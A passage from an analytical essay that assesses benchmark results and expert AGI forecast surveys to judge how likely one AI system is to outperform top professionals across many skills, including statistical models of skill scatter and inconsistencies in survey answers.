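| Harmonic mean | 0% | 50% |

The ordinary average hardly changes, but the other two rise sharply. The first geometric mean should be 0%, since multiplying by zero gives zero, but Fourati replaces zero with one millionth. With a minimum of 1% instead, the geometric mean would be 39%, so the 16% figure reflects his choice of minimum as much as GPT-5's abilities.

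He also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's score on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which was 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support because choosing a different benchmark would have led to a different figure.

Whether a weak ability should count this heavily depends on the work. An agent that can't store memories might keep written notes, as a forgetful person does. The scores also stop at 100%, so they can show that a system is worse than an educated adult at something but not that it is in the top 10% of workers.

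### Estimating level and scatter

A win rate against professionals can be related to the level and scatter of an AI system. Suppose again that skill has a standard deviation of 1 among professionals, and that work quality and grading involve no luck. If a system's level is *m* and its scatter is *s*, its average win rate against randomly chosen professionals is

Φ(*m*/√(1 + *s*²))

The square root combines the variation among professionals with the system's variation from task to task. The table applies the formula to a 74% win rate, roughly GDPval's best result if ties count as wins. It also gives the win rate at which a system would have an even chance of reaching the top 10% on all eight tasks.

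| Scatter *s* | Level *m* at a 74% win rate | Chance of the top 10% on all eight | Win rate for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.000008% | 96.1% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.03% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7% | 95.7% |

Different combinations of level and scatter can produce the same win rate. A more uneven system must have a higher level to win 74% of the time, so the chance in the third column rises with scatter. But the win rate needed for an even chance is about 96% or 97% in every row. For the top 0.1% on all eight tasks, it would be about 99% or more. Luck in the work or the grading would lower these figures, so the best GDPval result may be closer to the standard than it looks, though it is probably still well short.

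The Remote Labor Index gives a much lower level. With a scatter of 1, Fable 5's 15.8% pass rate puts it about 1.4 standard deviations below the average professional, while a 74% win rate would put a model 0.9 above. The gap of 2.3 is only a rough indication because the two figures come from different models, comparison groups and standards, but it suggests that scatter across kinds of digital work is large, probably more than 1.

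The best AI result on GDPval has risen from 47.6% to 74%, and the best on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 15.8%. It is less clear whether AI performance is becoming more even across skills, because an average can rise whether a system improves everywhere or only in areas where it was already fairly good. Researchers could find out by giving one system and many workers the same varied tasks, and repeating this with each new system.

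### Work outside the studies

None of the four studies of AI at work tests physical labour, and they leave out much of the work that depends on other people. GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge or proprietary software. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and project management. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it also excludes projects whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

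Agents' Last Exam includes projects that took specialists weeks, and some Remote Labor Index projects took people over 100 hours. The AI systems worked for at most five hours on a task in Agents' Last Exam and 24 hours on a Remote Labor Index project. Each task ends with a finished piece of work, whereas someone who runs a large organisation has to decide what to work on, respond to other people and live with the results of earlier decisions for years.

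Three of the rarity argument's eight areas are therefore almost untested: controlling physical systems, getting people to do what the system wants and running large organisations. Even if a system were certain to be in the top 10% of workers in the other five, its chance of being in the top 10% in all eight would depend entirely on these three.

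## Evidence from forecasts and expert surveys

Researchers have hardly tested AI systems on skills such as running a large organisation, so estimates for those skills rest mostly on expert judgement. Experts have given many dates for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which most definitions describe as machines passing some threshold on every task in a list. Two experts who agree about the pace of AI progress can give dates decades apart because they have different lists and thresholds in mind.

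### How the definitions differ

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, grades general systems against skilled adults, with levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. It does not predict when systems will reach each level. The forecasting site Metaculus collects predictions of when one system will pass several named tests, and calls such a system "weakly general AI".

Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, chose a conversation test in which human judges try in good faith to tell the system from a person in the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. The judges can steer the conversation towards whatever the system does worst, so the result depends largely on its weakest skill.

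The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a standard much closer to the one in the rarity argument. One commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much as human labour. It is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so workers who improve by using AI don't make the standard harder to meet.

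AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which covered two very broad milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

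| Definition | Threshold | Breadth | Compared with | Must one system do it all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Skilled adults | Yes |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | A pass on each test | Several named tests | Each test's own standard | Yes |
| Samotsvety | Judges can't identify the machine | Any topic the judges raise | A top-5% person with access to experts | Yes |
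| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th percentile on 90% of tasks | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Professionals in 2025 | Yes |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Better and cheaper | Every task | Human workers | No |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Better and cheaper | Every occupation | Human workers | No |

A thousand specialised machines, each better than people at its own task, would count as high-level machine intelligence. So the AI Impacts dates are compatible with the rarity argument, whose proponent expected specialised systems to be best in each area.

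Requiring success in every occupation is very demanding. Suppose there are 400 mainly non-physical occupations, and a system has a 99% chance of meeting the Institute's standard in each one, independently. It would meet the standard in 396 of them on average, but would succeed in all 400 only 1.8% of the time. With a 99.9% chance in each, that rises to about 67%.

The level a system needs also depends on how its weaknesses are spread across occupations. With a scatter of 1 and the same mix of strong and weak tasks in every occupation, it needs a level of about 2.6 to reach the 90th percentile on 90% of the tasks. If half of the variance in its standing lies between occupations, so that it does badly in some occupations overall, it needs a level of about 4.3 for an even chance of meeting that standard in all 400. If luck did not affect the work or the grading, the system would beat randomly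 chosen professionals about 96.5% of the time in the first case and 99.9% in the second. The best GDPval result so far is roughly 74%.

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until someone states the set of tasks, how often each one comes up, the measure of performance and the resources allowed. The Forecasting Research Institute states most of these but not how to count or weight the tasks. Majumdar shows that a very small change in the mix of tasks can mean a system no longer counts as AGI. For example, a system that passes on 91% of an occupation's tasks meets the 90% rule, but it fails if the tasks it can't do grow from 9% to 11% of the list.

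### The latest dates

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest AI Impacts results. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In the table, "superforecasters" are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

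| Event | When people made the forecast | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | By July 2026 | 2028 (August) |
| AI Impacts, every task | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

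The Institute's dates, including 2050, are conditional on the event happening before 2100, so they are earlier than unconditional dates would be. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would. Multiplying the conditional probability for each date by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall 50% date around 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions.

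The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when more than half of its panel would *agree* that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks colleagues will take ten years to accept it, should answer 2050. The Institute had already corrected the wording of *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, after readers objected to how it described similar forecasts of what panelists would say. titotal published an analysis of the error.

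A footnote in the 2026 results adds another ambiguity by describing the AGI date as the first year in which a commercial system beats *top* human performance on the *vast majority* of non-physical work tasks. A system that was excellent at most tasks but very poor in a few occupations could meet this standard and fail the main one. A system at the 95th percentile in everything would meet only the main standard.

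Despite these problems, the 80% figure shows that the median expert does not apply the rarity argument to AI. Presumably nobody is better than 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation, so an expert who treated an AI system like a randomly chosen person would have given a probability near zero. But the experts were judging the top 10%, and none of the forecasts in the table covers the top 0.1% or whether one system would also outperform its rivals.

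A survey that used a looser definition of AGI produced much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The definition may explain only part of the difference from the other surveys, because the sample was small and the respondents were different people.

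Forecasts for narrower skills also give early dates. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI systems will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Mertens and colleagues expect that, if recent trends continue, the best language models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard by 2030, with success rates of 88% to 97%.

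### Why "all tasks" can't come before the hardest task

Machines can do every task by a given year only if they can do the hardest one by then. The chance that they can do all tasks by 2040 therefore can't exceed the chance that they can do any single task by 2040. Similarly, the year when the chance of doing all tasks reaches 50% can't be earlier than the year when it reaches 50% for any single task.

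The date when a whole set of tasks becomes feasible can easily be later than the median date for each task. If eight tasks each have a 50% chance of becoming feasible by 2040, the chance that all eight are feasible by then is 0.4% if the dates are independent and 11% if they follow the one-factor model with a correlation of 0.5. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how closely the dates are linked as well as a date for each task.

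Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey also estimated dates for 39 single tasks, which allows a rough check on their 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. The latest single-task date was about 2050, 27 years away, for solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics. The later date may not contradict the 2047 one, because machines could outperform human mathematicians without solving a problem that no human has solved.

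The task with the next-latest forecast was proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, at 22 years, or about 2045. A date of 2047 for all tasks is therefore barely possible, and only if hardly any task missing from the list is harder and most of the dates are closely linked. Each researcher saw only four of the 39 tasks, so none had to reconcile the whole list with the overall date.

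The forecast date for AI being able to do every task also seems to move independently of the dates for individual tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the overall date came forward by 13 years. The dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys came forward by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of those tasks were already expected soon, so their dates had less room to move, but the difference suggests that researchers don't derive the overall date from their forecasts for individual tasks.

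Researchers may also be poor at guessing which task will be the hardest. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the largest group of answers (91) fell under computing and mathematics, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners and technicians and 49 for management. Three years later, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. If top journals accept some of this work, machines will have reached the theorem-proving milestone nearly twenty years earlier than the survey forecast. They may well have done so before they can wire a new house, which the survey put at about 2040.

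Any of several tasks could be the last one AI learns to do, including some that nobody has listed, so a coherent forecast for "all tasks" should be later than the date for the task that looks hardest today.

### "Every task" against "every occupation"

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Researchers have nevertheless put the second milestone much later:

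| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In all three surveys, the predicted date for automating every occupation was about four times as far away as the predicted date for automating every task. The number of years between the two dates has nearly halved, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present.

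Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differed, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some researchers may have thought of physical work only when they considered occupations.

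Other respondents may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines. The survey told them to consider only whether automation was feasible, but that instruction is easy to miss. Even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes the occupations milestone as requiring economic deployment.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that researchers may not have been thinking carefully, or may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines become better at every task. But the survey told them to ignore such cases too, giving jury members as an example. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for generations.

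Another possible explanation, suggested by the rarity argument, is that researchers pictured a separate machine for each task but a single machine for each occupation, which would have to combine dozens of tasks over months of work. That would justify some delay between the two milestones, but much less than half a century. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the survey's wording doesn't require a single machine for either milestone.

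The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations also appears in the raw answers from 2023, so it doesn't come from the way AI Impacts combined them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports these answers. Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to reach a given probability. For a 50% chance, their median answers were 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. The other half estimated the probability of each milestone within a given number of years. For the next 20 years, their median answers were 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

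The form of the question alone makes a large difference to the forecast. Researchers who named the year when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task gave a combined date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities implied a date 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two groups equally because they didn't know which form was more accurate, so the published date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

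Adamczewski also merged the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This stops people from quoting whichever date suits them. But if the two questions made researchers think of different events, the merged forecast doesn't describe either event.

The researchers also disagreed widely. On the merged question, a quarter gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. For the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100, the answers formed one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. An average of 50% can therefore come from two confident groups that disagree, even if few individuals would put the chance near 50%.

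### How far to trust the dates

Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on specific tests. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task an AI model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR, a research organisation, estimates these lengths from the time human experts need to do the tasks. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

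These errors are a reason to move the forecast dates for mathematics and software earlier. They are a weaker reason to move the forecast date for one agent outperforming most workers across many skills, because that date depends on the skills in which AI systems improve most slowly. Experts could be far too cautious about software and still be right, or even too optimistic, about managing people.

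Forecasters with early dates have also revised them. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November update, whose title gives 2027 as the probable year of the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself. Automating AI research could bring many skills within reach at about the same time, though it would not in itself make a system a good negotiator or manager. The dates for those skills would then be more closely linked, and the date when one agent has them all would be nearer to the date for the hardest skill.

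The AI Impacts results have further weaknesses. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey replied. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published. As 80,000 Hours points out, publishing AI research doesn't make someone good at predicting trends across the whole field.

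Genewein and colleagues add that a median date may be of little use for decisions when small errors compound. They estimate that *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If the true rate could be anywhere from fivefold to twentyfold, the highest and lowest projections would differ by a factor of about a million after ten years.

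A survey could remove much of the ambiguity by asking the same people when they expect AI to pass the threshold in each of the rarity argument's eight areas, and when they expect the first single system to pass it in all eight. Comparing the answers would show whether their forecasts are coherent and how close together they expect the skills to arrive.
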